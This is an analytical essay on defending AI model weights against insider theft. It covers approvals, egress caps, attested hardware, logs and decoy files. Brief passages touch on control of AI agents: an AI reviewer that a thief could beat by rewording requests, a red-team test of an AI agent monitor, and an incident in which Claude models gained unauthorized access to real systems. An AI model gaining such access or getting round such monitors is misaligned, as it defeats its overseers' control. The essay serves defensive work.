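The weakest assumption here is that engineers become disloyal independently of each other. Two engineers may share a grievance, or the same foreign service may have recruited both, which makes a disloyal pair more likely than the table shows. Two disloyal engineers who don't know about each other are less dangerous, because either would take a big risk by asking the other for help. An intelligence service that controlled both could introduce them.

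A developer can lower the risk further by keeping approvers separate from requesters, as Google does with its group of leads. If 25 people can all approve each other's requests, the chance that at least two are disloyal is 2.6%. If 20 of them can only make requests and the other five can only approve them, a theft needs one disloyal person from each group, and the chance falls to 0.9%. But then those five people have to review all the requests.

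### When approval becomes routine

These figures assume that an honest approver always recognizes a thief's request, but approvers will often miss one because almost every request they see is genuine. If 20 engineers ask for access five times a week, approvers read about 5,000 requests a year. Most approvers will never see a dishonest request in their careers, so for them approving quickly will have been the right decision every time.

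The next table gives the chance of a theft if honest approvers sometimes miss a bad request. It keeps the invented 1% and assumes that a lone thief tries once and that a disloyal pair always succeeds.

| Chance that an honest approver lets a thief's request through | Pool of 100 | Pool of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 45% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 17% |
| 100% | 63% | 18% |

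In the small pool, when approvers are inattentive 90% of the time, a theft is almost as likely as it would be with no second check. A company that has cut its pool to 20 therefore has more to gain from making its approvers more attentive than from cutting the pool to 15.

The nearest evidence from an AI developer is that many of Anthropic's staff became careless about approving their coding agent's commands. Those staff were approving a program's actions, and refusing a colleague is harder. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or "someone standing over their desk". They advise companies to make sure people can say no before building an approval system, and suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards. Their advice comes from experience at Google, and they give no figures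 for how often approvers make the wrong decision.

A developer could measure its own approvers' miss rate by having its security team file fake requests, with an odd destination or a reason that doesn't fit the files, and count how many get through. If approvers pass 12 out of 40, the miss rate is about 30%. Kelly gave the example of US airport security, which sometimes tests its screeners by sending forbidden items past them. He was wary of sting operations that try to lure random employees into a theft, partly because of the legal concern about entrapment. Tests of attention are much more ordinary. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails, and Kelly had never heard of anyone losing a job for falling for one.

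Denied requests need review too, because a thief can ask again. If each honest approver independently has a 10% chance of missing a bad request, a thief who tries five of them has a 41% chance of getting through. The IAEA wants sites to review both approved and denied requests for access. It also helps if the system assigns the approver, so that an engineer can't wait for a colleague who approves requests without checking them.

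The most effective remedy is probably to reduce the number of requests. Google says safe proxies have largely removed the need for temporary access grants, and that the remaining ones for its most sensitive roles are "exceedingly rare". Staff review each of these afterwards, partly to find out which tool would have made it unnecessary. If an AI developer automated its routine copying and cut requests from 5,000 a year to 50, approvers could read each one carefully and call the engineer about any that seemed strange.

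### Emergency access

When the approval system itself breaks down, engineers can use breakglass access, a mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Barrett and colleagues recommend that only the team responsible for keeping services running be able to use it, in some designs only from special rooms with extra physical protection. They also recommend monitoring every use closely and testing the mechanism regularly so that it works when needed.

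Google's 2024 account describes stricter rules. Even emergency access to its most critical services needs another person's approval, except in a lockout, when engineers have lost the normal ways into their own systems. Google keeps the login keys for lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records all use of them.

That seems the right rule for weights. An ordinary outage doesn't justify skipping the second person's approval, since an on-call engineer can wake a colleague and lose only a few minutes. Lockouts are rare enough that a developer could go further than Google and keep the keys in a safe that takes two people to open.

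Google reviews emergency access at two levels. Teams may meet weekly to go over recent uses, and colleagues know the work well enough to notice that someone keeps using emergency rights to reach a system he doesn't need. A central team looks for patterns that no single team would see, such as an intruder moving from one team's systems to another's.

These reviews would come too late for weights, which a thief could copy and sell before they take place. The records may also be poor. Barrett and colleagues warn that a motivated and knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record typed commands, and that even a complete transcript may be difficult to follow. For systems that hold weights, the developer could immediately alert someone on the security team whenever an engineer uses emergency rights, so that they can join the session and watch. This would also help against an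 engineer who causes an outage to get the rights.

If people use emergency access every day, its use no longer works as a warning. Barrett and colleagues think this depends on a company's culture, and that without the right culture the audits become "rubber stamps". The developer can count the uses each month. If the number keeps rising, the ordinary approval process is probably too slow, and the developer should fix that before blaming the engineers.

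### An AI as the second reviewer

An AI reviewer could compare every request with its ticket, read every command in a session, and check the last request of the night as carefully as the first. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a cautious use of AI review. To keep engineers productive, Claude helps people review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and speeds up checks of minor updates to changes that a reviewer has already approved. The report describes approval of access to weights as peer review and doesn't mention an AI giving that approval.

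An engineer who wanted to hide something in a change would have good reason to add it after a colleague had approved the rest, so an AI reviewer would first have to judge whether a later update is really minor.

Requiring an AI's approval as well as a human's should make theft less likely. Anthropic's AI supervisor missed 9% of simulated attacks, which can serve as a placeholder, although reviewing access requests is a different task. In a pool of 20 people whose honest approvers miss half of all bad requests, the chance of a theft was 10%. Adding an AI that misses 9% lowers it to about 0.9%, if the AI's misses are independent of the human's. Part of the reduction comes from the AI checking requests that two disloyal engineers approve for each other, which no honest person would otherwise see.

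If the AI replaced the human reviewer, one disloyal person could steal the weights alone. On the same figures, the chance of a theft would be only 18% × 9%, or about 1.6%, if the thief made a single attempt. But he may be able to keep trying, because a program may just refuse again where a person who had refused a colleague twice would start to suspect him. If he can try ten wordings and each has a separate 9% chance of approval, he has a 61% chance of getting at least one approved. Wording that works once may work every time. A developer that uses an AI reviewer should send its refusals to a person.

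Platform engineers also have an advantage over an AI reviewer because some of them run it. A deployment engineer may be able to change its instructions, replace it with a weaker model or switch it off, none of which he could do to a human colleague. Teams whose requests the AI reviews therefore shouldn't control it.

An AI approver also deters thieves less than a colleague does. To get past a colleague, a thief has to lie to someone who knows him, will remember the conversation and can describe it to an investigator. Some people who would try to trick a program wouldn't lie to a colleague.

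## Limits on outgoing data, and hardware that shuts administrators out

A colleague could correctly approve an engineer's request to move 40 checkpoints, and the engineer could decide during the move to keep a copy of one. The approval system would not catch this, because his access is legitimate. The developer can still limit how fast data leaves its systems, which gives it time to notice the extra copy. It can also use hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even from the machines' administrators, so the file he copies is useless to him.

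### How long a copy takes

With an egress limit in place, the time a thief needs is simple to work out:

Transfer time = file size ÷ permitted rate

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, 9.3 days at 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, and 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

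A thief can halve these times by rounding the weights to half a byte each. Smaller models also take less time to send out. One with 100 billion weights at one byte each would take 22 hours at 10 megabits per second. The developer should therefore base its cap on the smallest version worth stealing. The cap works equally well on an encrypted file, unlike a scanner that looks for weights by their contents.

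### Time to notice

An egress limit slows theft but doesn't prevent it. A patient engineer could wait 93 days for a checkpoint. The delay helps only if somebody might notice the transfer in the meantime. The table shows the chance that a thief finishes unnoticed, assuming the developer has the same chance of noticing each day. The two daily chances it uses are invented.

| Permitted rate | Time to send 1 terabyte | Finishes unnoticed (10% daily chance of detection) | Finishes unnoticed (1% daily chance of detection) |
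|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 91% | 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 38% | 91% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.006% | 39% |

With the better monitoring, cutting the rate from 10 megabits to 1 makes detection nearly certain instead of likely, but with the worse monitoring the thief still has a 39% chance of escaping detection at the slowest rate. These figures probably overstate the developer's chances of catching the thief, because they treat each day as an independent chance of detection. A monitoring system that misses a steady trickle of data one day will probably miss it the next.

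The delay also makes late detection more useful. If a developer notices a 93-day transfer after a month, it can cut the connection while the thief has only a third of the file.

When Anthropic introduced its own limits in May 2025, it similarly said that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, and that security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it "very difficult" to take the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

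### Why the cap can't be as low as the developer likes

The environment that holds the weights also has to send out the model's answers, so any cap on outgoing data must be high enough to let them through. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a popular service that generates a million tokens per second sends out at least 32 megabits per second, enough to carry a 1-terabyte model in just under three days. The real figure is higher, because the formatting around each token can take up far more space than the token, and images and audio need much more. A total cap of 10 megabits per second would cut off most of this service's customers.

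The developer can avoid this conflict by separating the traffic. Answers leave through a gateway that passes only model output in the expected format, and all other outgoing data gets a much lower cap. Engineers' error reports and usage statistics rarely need to be large, so that cap can stay low even if the model becomes more popular.

Migrations are harder to fit under a cap. Moving 40 checkpoints of 1 terabyte each at 10 megabits per second would take just over a year, so a developer with several data centres needs a faster route between them. That route should lead only to fixed destinations, because an engineer who could add one could bypass the cap. The developer also has to add up the caps across sites, because someone with rights at ten sites that each allow 1 megabit per second could send out 10 megabits per second in total.

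Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a related control, which uses the cloud providers' policy systems to prevent weights from being written to storage outside the company's security perimeter. This matters because a copy from one cloud account to another may stay entirely on the provider's network, where the developer's cap on outgoing data might not apply.

### Who can change the cap

A cap is normally a setting in network equipment or a cloud account, and the network engineers in the earlier table of roles are the people who change it. If one of them raises it from 1 megabit to 1 gigabit per second, a theft that would have taken 93 days takes 2.2 hours. An engineer might also raise it for a good reason during an outage and forget to lower it, leaving an opening for an accomplice or an intruder.

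A change to the cap should therefore need a second person's approval, like a change to access rights. A waiting period would also help. RAND's fourth security level already includes a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that gives access to weights, and a developer could apply the same wait to increases in the cap. Engineers would complain during a migration, but they can plan most migrations more than a day ahead.

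Developers can also enforce limits outside the machine that sends the data. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes a product for running AI agents that uses a separate NVIDIA processor to monitor each agent's traffic and stop the agent if it goes outside its permitted boundary. According to the announcement, this works even if the agent escapes the software that confines it. Similarly, an engineer with full rights on a server couldn't switch off a limit that a separate processor enforces. But the vendor's platform also sets up that processor and updates its policy, so the platform's administrators could presumably still loosen the policy.

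### What developers have reported

In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" and described them as more unusual and experimental than its other new measures, which mostly followed established practice. To set limits, its staff had to find out how data was flowing out of its systems, which the company reported as a benefit that didn't depend on catching a thief. The company also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and that egress limits were a step toward that.

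Limits on outgoing data came first in Anthropic's February 2026 list of ten notable security controls. The company claimed only that they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". They were still on the list in August, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls, and the public version doesn't show which six. Neither the 2025 report nor the February one gives the permitted rate. Withholding it is sensible, because a thief who knew the rate that triggers an alert would stay below it, but outsiders therefore can't tell whether a theft would take hours or months.

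Other developers' limits are harder to assess. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US developers to have the option of reaching RAND's highest security level. In May 2025, she informally estimated that most frontier developers were somewhere between finishing RAND's second level and getting solidly to the third, with some still much lower (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to scale this back. A data centre's cap on outgoing data does not protect those copies. The situation may have improved since then.

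### Keeping weights encrypted while the model runs

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but on ordinary servers, such as those at the fictional lab Larch, administrators can usually read the decrypted weights in memory.

Confidential computing closes this gap with processors that reserve a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, for one program or virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others). The processor encrypts that memory or blocks access to it, so neither the machine's administrator nor its operating system can read it. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's recent AI chips extend the protection to the GPU, which does most of a model's calculations.

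This protection is only useful if the decryption key never goes to an unprotected machine, or to a protected machine running the wrong software. Attestation is the process by which a processor proves which software it runs. In a typical design, the developer keeps the keys in a separate service, the key broker, which releases them as follows:

1. A serving machine starts a protected virtual machine. As it starts, the processor records digital fingerprints of the software it loads, from the firmware (the basic code that starts the hardware) upwards.
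2. The virtual machine asks the broker for the key to the weights. The broker sends back a random number, so that nobody can use an old report to answer a new request.
3. The CPU and the GPU each produce a report that contains the fingerprints, the security settings and the random number. They sign the reports with secret keys that are unique to each chip and that the manufacturer vouches for. The CPU's report also includes a lock, a public encryption key that the virtual machine has just created and that only it can open.
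4. The broker checks the signatures and compares the reports with its release policy, which lists the approved software, firmware versions and settings. A machine in debugging mode, for example, should fail this check.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's lock and sends it.
6. The virtual machine opens the key, decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts to serve the model.

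If a cluster engineer changes the serving program so that it saves the weights somewhere else, the program's fingerprint changes and the broker does not release the key. A storage engineer can still copy the encrypted file, since that is his job, but he can't run it. For Larch, this would restore the separation between the people who hold the files and the people who control the keys.

### Designs in use

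The parts for hardware that shuts administrators out are already on sale. According to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Google Cloud documents support for protected virtual machines that combine Intel's TDX with NVIDIA's H100 chips. *EnclaveX* (2026) combines TDX with the newer H200 and adds attestation around the model. Help Net Security describes a product in which Fortanix software checks each machine's CPU, GPU and firmware.

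Most of these products are meant to protect customers' data, but the same mechanism can protect a developer's weights from whoever runs the machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard made for that purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it showed how the rules would work but did not test them on hardware.

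Amazon takes another approach with Nitro, the system beneath its rented servers. The company says that Nitro gives Amazon staff no way to log in to those servers or read customers' data on them. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that contradicted this. Nitro helps a developer that worries about its cloud provider's administrators, but it does little about the developer's own platform engineers, who still have administrator rights inside the rented machines. To shut them out too, the developer needs to remove those rights or use attestation to keep the weights off any machine they can look into.

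### What it costs

People often avoided confidential computing because it slowed systems down, but recent tests suggest that the slowdown can be small. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput (the amount of text produced per second) on H100 chips. The loss shrank when the chips handled more requests at once or longer inputs. *EnclaveX* found that its attestation layer caused no slowdown beyond that of the protected virtual machine, because the layer doesn't interfere with the running model.

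Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one physical machine with the newer B200 chips, with confidential computing on and off. The protection reduced performance by 1% to 3% when the software was configured correctly, and by 30% to 40% with standard software, because of avoidable settings. A service that needs 10,000 chips would need about 200 more at a 2% loss and about 5,400 more at a 35% loss. Both researchers are from Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in a low number, but they also published the high one.

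Asad and Grunseid trace the slowdown to two sources. One is a fixed delay for each operation the host machine performs, which matters less when the chips process many requests together. The other is encrypting traffic between GPUs, which slows the system more when the chips spend a larger share of their time exchanging data. A frontier model is spread over many chips, so this encryption could slow it more than the small models in some of these tests. *EnclaveX* used a model with 8 billion weights, and the H100 benchmark used models with about 7 and 30 billion on a single chip. Protected mode can also slow model loading. The H100 benchmark cites an earlier study in which switching between models took longer, a drawback for a developer that serves dozens of versions.

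Engineers also lose some convenience that these measurements don't capture. An on-call engineer can no longer log in to a faulty serving machine and examine its memory. He has to rely on reports from the approved software, or restart the machine and hope the fault doesn't return. This is probably a bigger obstacle than losing 3% of throughput.

### Known weaknesses

Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine and special equipment can defeat some of these protections, and manufacturers often exclude such attacks from their security guarantees. A platform engineer who works from home can't carry out such an attack alone, but a data-centre technician might be able to. Technicians are therefore more important as possible insiders than they were when the weights were readable in memory, and the protection also depends on locked racks and escorted maintenance.

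Flaws in the processors' firmware are another weakness. Manufacturers fix them with updates, but a machine with old firmware can still produce a genuine, signed report. The broker has to refuse outdated versions, so somebody has to keep the release policy current. Frequent policy updates become routine, and reviewers may approve them carelessly, as they may with frequent access requests.

Attestation also can't show that the approved software is safe. An approved program with one of the leaky functions RAND warned about would still have the fingerprint the broker checks for. Reviewers have to find the flaw before they approve the program.

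Developers still need egress limits when the weights are encrypted. The weights take up terabytes, but the key that decrypts them is typically 32 bytes, small enough to pass under any cap. If a developer let encrypted checkpoints leave freely, a single later leak of the key would expose every copy already outside. The cap should therefore apply to encrypted weights too, except on the route between the developer's own sites.

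### Who still has to be trusted

Hardware isolation changes which people could take the weights. The table compares their positions, assuming that the developer has encrypted every stored copy.

| Person | On ordinary servers | With attested key release |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster engineer | Can usually read weights in memory | Can stop or restart the model but not read its memory |
| Storage engineer | Can copy encrypted files, and can read the weights if he also runs the servers | Can copy only encrypted files |
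| Cloud provider's administrator | May be able to read memory | Shut out, apart from physical attacks and hardware flaws |
| Deployment engineer | Can change programs that read the weights | Can do so only if someone signs and approves the new version |
| People who sign the serving software | Can approve a program that leaks weights | Can still do so, and now hold one of the few remaining routes |
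| People who set the release policy | This role may not exist | Can allow an unsafe program or machine to receive the key |
| Chip manufacturer | Has no special role in access to the weights | Vouches for the signature on every report |

A developer should scrutinize most closely the people who sign the software and set the policy. An engineer who can do both can approve his own program and give it access to the key, and the hardware will enforce that decision. The key broker's administrators need the same scrutiny if they can export a key or bypass the policy.

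The hypothetical company described earlier had 29 people who could take the weights, which gave a 44% chance of at least one leak on Nevo's illustrative figure. If hardware isolation left only six people who could sign serving software or change the release policy, the chance would fall to about 11%. Requiring two of the six to approve every change would reduce it to about 0.6%, provided that they turn disloyal independently and honest colleagues always notice a bad change.

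Signed programs also have to be traceable to reviewed code. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had a secure build pipeline (the system that turns source code into finished programs) with signature checks based on SLSA, an industry framework. With such a pipeline, the people who approve a program can verify that it came from reviewed code, so nobody can substitute a different program under the same name.

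These protections do not cover weights outside the protected machines. Training and research are harder to do inside those machines than serving customers is, because researchers change their programs constantly and some of their tools need full access to the weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model research and development. It also considered a pilot in which staff would use APIs for all work with its models, including training, instead of handling raw weights. It chose two other projects in April 2026.

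One of the projects Anthropic did choose might indirectly help against theft. The company has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, and it now signs all its internal token traffic. The stated purpose is to detect tampering with its models, but a gateway that could verify outputs could also block data that failed the check, making it harder to pass off other data as the model's output.

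### Isolated networks

An air-gapped network is stricter than an egress limit because it has no ordinary connection to the outside. A platform engineer would have to work at a secured site or use one of a few tightly controlled links, which Anthropic calls "green lines".

Anthropic has changed its view of isolated networks several times. In May 2026 it wrote that after initial discussions it was sceptical that they were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By 19 October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much productivity its staff would lose, and had looked at the systems that would take longest to change. Anthropic's (2026) Frontier Safety Roadmap now includes a plan to deploy systems that run its models in isolated environments "in the near future". The company also admits that it didn't give much attention to matching physical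 security in the prototypes. In the same update it added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security, because it is building more of its own data centres and running more machines without a cloud provider's software layer beneath them, which means its own engineers will run that layer instead.

Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model at RAND's fifth security level. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, is a partial answer. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and have to work inside accredited networks, according to Anthropic's February report, so people can use a model on a closed network if they are on it too. This arrangement wouldn't work for the general public, because their requests have to come in from the internet. Thiergart also doubts that developers could persuade their best engineers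 to move to remote data centres, which would limit how far they could isolate research.

Isolation also depends on correct configuration. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got unauthorized access to real computer systems after a mistake left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. No weights were involved. A developer should regularly test its isolation by trying to send harmless data out, and the testers shouldn't be the people who built the network.

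Isolated networks still need software updates and new data, which staff often bring in on drives. A drive can also carry out a whole model without being slowed by egress limits. The NSA had trouble reducing the number of people allowed to move data this way, even after Snowden. A developer can disable the ports on most machines, keep a numbered stock of encrypted drives, and have one person fill a drive and another carry it. The developer should also destroy failed drives on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer. Anthropic's 2025 report mentions procedures for securely destroying media. Data-centre technicians replace failed drives all the time, so a missing one could easily look like routine maintenance unless somebody counts them.

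## Copy records, independent logs and alerts

Approvals, egress limits and protected hardware make weights harder to copy, but some engineers will still have permission to copy them. If one of these engineers makes an extra copy during an approved job, the developer can learn of it only from its own records. The developer therefore needs a list of the copies that should exist, logs that the engineer can't alter, and someone to read the alerts in time.

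### A register of authorized copies

A copy register lists every authorized copy of the weights with its owner, purpose, location and expiry date. Larch, the fictional lab, might list a converted copy of its newest model that serves European customers from its second data centre. A named deployment engineer owns the copy, which expires on 31 March. The entry should also include the file's size and digital fingerprint so that Larch can check whether the file has changed.

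Engineers won't keep a list of copies up to date by hand, so the approval system should write it. When a second person approves a migration of 40 checkpoints, the system adds 40 entries for the new copies and sets an expiry date for the old copies. Copies on serving machines come and go too quickly for separate entries, so one entry can cover a whole deployment, for example up to 60 groups of servers in one region.

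The register is of little use until somebody compares it with the copies that exist. Every night, Larch's security team could collect a list of files from each storage system and a count of loaded models from the cluster software. If the register lists 130 stored copies, the storage systems report 133, and 129 match, then one registered copy is missing and four copies are unregistered.

| What the comparison finds | Common innocent cause | Why it matters |
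|---|---|---|
| A copy in storage with no entry | A researcher's test, or a leftover from a conversion | It could be the first step of a theft |
| An entry with no copy in storage | Someone deleted the file early | Someone may have moved it |
| A copy past its expiry date | Nobody deleted it | It is one more copy to protect, with no purpose |
| A copy whose fingerprint has changed | Someone replaced it with a newer version | Someone may have tampered with it |

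Nearly all of Larch's discrepancies will have innocent causes, and the register's main benefit may be tidier storage. A forgotten copy in an old test folder often has looser access rules than the original, so deleting it removes an easy target whether or not anyone was planning to steal it.

A fingerprint identifies an exact copy even if it is renamed, but not a rounded or encrypted copy. Larch should therefore ask for an owner and a purpose for every large collection of files in the environment that holds the weights, whatever the files appear to contain. Anthropic's rule against writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter would also help, because it leaves fewer places to search.

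### What a register misses

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the register can reveal a theft only if the developer finds an extra copy somewhere it can search. The developer can't use the register to find copies that have already left the company.

It may also miss a copy inside the company. If the storage engineers produce the list of files, one of them could leave out his own copy, so the security team should collect the list itself, with permission to see file names and sizes but not to open the files. A storage administrator may still be able to falsify what the system reports, so Larch needs a second figure from a source the administrator doesn't control, such as the cloud provider's bill. If the listed files add up to 133 terabytes and the provider charges for 140, somebody should explain the difference.

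A nightly comparison also misses a copy that an engineer makes and deletes during the day, or sends straight out without storing it as a file. Such copies leave traces only in the logs.

### Nickolas Sharp's administrator access

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a New York company that made wireless equipment. The Justice Department calls it Company-1, and SecurityWeek identifies it as Ubiquiti. According to the department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, he had access to credentials for the company's cloud servers. In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, he repeatedly misused his administrator access to download gigabytes of confidential data. He changed the company's log retention rules and renamed records of his sessions to make coworkers seem responsible.

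By January 2021 Sharp was working on the team that dealt with the breach. Pretending to be an anonymous hacker, he sent the company a ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. The company refused, and he published some of the files. FBI agents searched his home in March, and he lied to them. Days later he posed as a whistleblower and prompted news stories that blamed an unknown hacker. The company's shares fell by about 20%, a loss of more than $4 billion.

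Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison that May. Prosecutors wrote this account, but his plea supports the main facts. He stole company data, and the account mentions no model weights. But his position resembled that of a platform engineer, because he had access to the data, could change the records of that access, and helped clean up after the theft.

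An AI developer with a similar arrangement might never learn who took its weights. It could also blame an innocent engineer, since the records would point to one.

### Who should keep the logs

The IAEA wants nuclear sites to record who accesses sensitive information and when, and to protect the record from modification. At an AI developer, this means that engineers should be unable to alter or delete a log entry as soon as their action creates it. The storage and cluster systems can send entries immediately to a separate account that the log team administers. Platform engineers may need to read the logs to repair faults, but they should have no right to delete entries or change how long the company keeps them.

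The log team could still alter the records itself. One common protection chains the entries together with digital fingerprints:

Fingerprint of an entry = fingerprint of (the entry's text + the previous entry's fingerprint)

If somebody changes or deletes a log entry, the fingerprints of all later entries no longer match. A member of the log team could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change. To reveal such a change, someone outside the team, perhaps in the legal department, can keep a copy of each day's last fingerprint, which a recalculated chain wouldn't match.

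The chain shows that nobody has edited an entry since the system wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. Sharp's renamed sessions show why entries should not rely on labels that users can edit. The name in each entry should come from the login system and the engineer's physical security key. When an AI agent takes an action, the entry also needs the name of the person who gave the agent its task.

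Missing log entries should also trigger an alert. If a storage system normally sends a thousand entries an hour and suddenly sends none, the log team should find out why within minutes, even though the cause will usually be a crashed machine.

Developers can also turn off logging by accident. On the vendor channel that Anthropic ran without its biological filters until April 2026, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught, according to ai.rud.is. As a result, nobody reviewed that traffic for eleven months. Anthropic could still search the conversations it had kept. Excluding its own testing, the search flagged 62 conversations, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. A developer should check that no single setting can turn off both an egress limit and its log.

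Anthropic reported in 2025 that it collected security events centrally, with automated analysis and alerts, but it didn't specify who could alter those logs. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents by attacking it for three weeks. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

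### What Google's monitoring missed

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took infrastructure secrets, was convicted in January 2026, but a federal judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the uploads, that the Chinese government would benefit. The ruling removed the seven counts of economic espionage and left the seven counts of trade-secret theft.

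On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* also reports a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

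Prosecutors said that Ding moved files from Google's network to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. At trial they counted more than 500 files, while a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. Those totals average about 10 to 20 files a week, far fewer than a software engineer handles in ordinary work, so a system that looks for unusual volume had little to detect.

Ding's other activities might have been more revealing. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer a few months after the uploads began, and he was joining its investor meetings by about December 2022. He founded his own company in 2023. Prosecutors said that he told Google about neither company. An intern scanned his badge several times while he was in China, so Google's building records placed him in his office. Comparing those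 records with his travel bookings or login locations might have exposed the contradiction, although few employers routinely do this and many employees would object.

According to the 2024 indictment, Google questioned Ding in December 2023 about a newer upload, and he said he wanted evidence of his own work. Google searched his older network activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his company. The search turned up the earlier uploads, the oldest of which was by then about 19 months old. If Google had deleted its logs after a year, it would have lost the record of the first seven months. A developer should therefore keep logs of weight operations for several years, which take up little space compared with the weights.

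Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" when he overturned the espionage counts, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing he called it "systematic" and "brazen". The theft lasted almost a year at a company with Google's resources, so a more careful one could presumably last longer.

Weights would have been harder to hide than Ding's documents. A thousand documents might take up a gigabyte, a thousandth the size of a 1-terabyte model. Sending out a terabyte would make most employees stand out, but a storage engineer routinely moves that much in a morning.

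### Ten false alerts a day

Nearly all alerts for unusual activity can be false, because legitimate operations on the weights far outnumber thefts. Suppose a developer's staff and programs carry out 10,000 legitimate operations on the weights every day, such as reading, copying and loading them, and the alert software wrongly flags 0.1% of these. That is 10 false alerts a day, or 36,500 in ten years. If one real theft happens in those ten years and the software flags it, there will be one true alert among 36,500 false ones.

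Chance that an alert is the theft = real alerts ÷ (real alerts + false alerts) = 1 ÷ 36,501, or about 0.003%

Reading ten alerts a day, at 15 minutes each, takes one person two and a half hours, which the developer can easily spare. But, like the approvers of access requests, that person will almost never see a real theft, and by the third year he may be closing alerts after a glance. If he dismisses half of them without investigating, a theft has a 50% chance of getting past him even if the software flags it.

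Software with a tenth of the false-alarm rate would still raise 3,650 false alerts for one real one. It would usually also miss more thefts, because it would have to ignore activity that is only slightly unusual. A second program can filter the alerts before a person sees them, as Anthropic does with the alerts about its AI agents, but if the filter discards a real alert, nobody will look at that theft.

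### Narrower work and decoy files

The developer can improve these odds by automating most of the operations that produce the alerts. Suppose programs with fixed sources and destinations perform 9,900 of the 10,000 daily operations, and people start the other 100 by hand. Larch can check the programs' copies against the copy register without statistics, since each copy either has an entry or doesn't. The alert software then judges only the 100 manual operations. At the same 0.1% rate, it raises an average of one false alert every ten days, or 365 in ten years.

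Larch could use some of this improvement to make the software more sensitive. If the software flagged 5% of the manual operations, it would raise five false alerts a day, half the original number, and catch much subtler departures from normal work. The engineers who can change the programs that run the 9,900 automatic operations would then need closer attention, so changes to those programs still need a second person's review.

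Anthropic similarly wrote in 2025 that egress limits and two-party control make monitoring access to the weights "more manageable". The IAEA recommends written procedures for recurring tasks because colleagues can notice a departure more easily if everybody normally does the job in the same way. It also suggests a daily or weekly schedule that operations staff approve in advance. A developer that schedules its migrations could ask about any large copy that isn't on the schedule.

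A decoy checkpoint is a file that nobody has a reason to open. It has the name and size of a real checkpoint but contains meaningless numbers. If someone opens or copies it, the log team gets an alert and no real weights are lost. The IAEA recommends decoys for nuclear sites' computer systems. Anthropic uses honeypots (decoy systems and files) but hasn't said whether they include fake weights.

Decoys still cause some false alerts. A new researcher may open the decoy folder by mistake, or a backup program may read its files. If this happens four times a year, the developer gets 40 false alerts in ten years.

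| Source of alerts | False alerts in ten years | Chance that an alert is the theft |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 daily operations | 36,500 | 1 in 36,501 |
| Only the 100 manual operations | 365 | 1 in 366 |
| Decoy checkpoints | 40 | 1 in 41 |

The table assumes the theft sets off an alert in each case, which is least certain for the decoys. They work best against an intruder or an employee who is looking around for something valuable. An engineer who deploys the newest model every week knows which file is real and doesn't need to open another. Decoys can still make him hesitate over models he doesn't work with, if few people know which files are fake. The register has to include the decoys, or the nightly comparison would expose them, so the security team should keep the list of decoys separately and make their register entries look ordinary.

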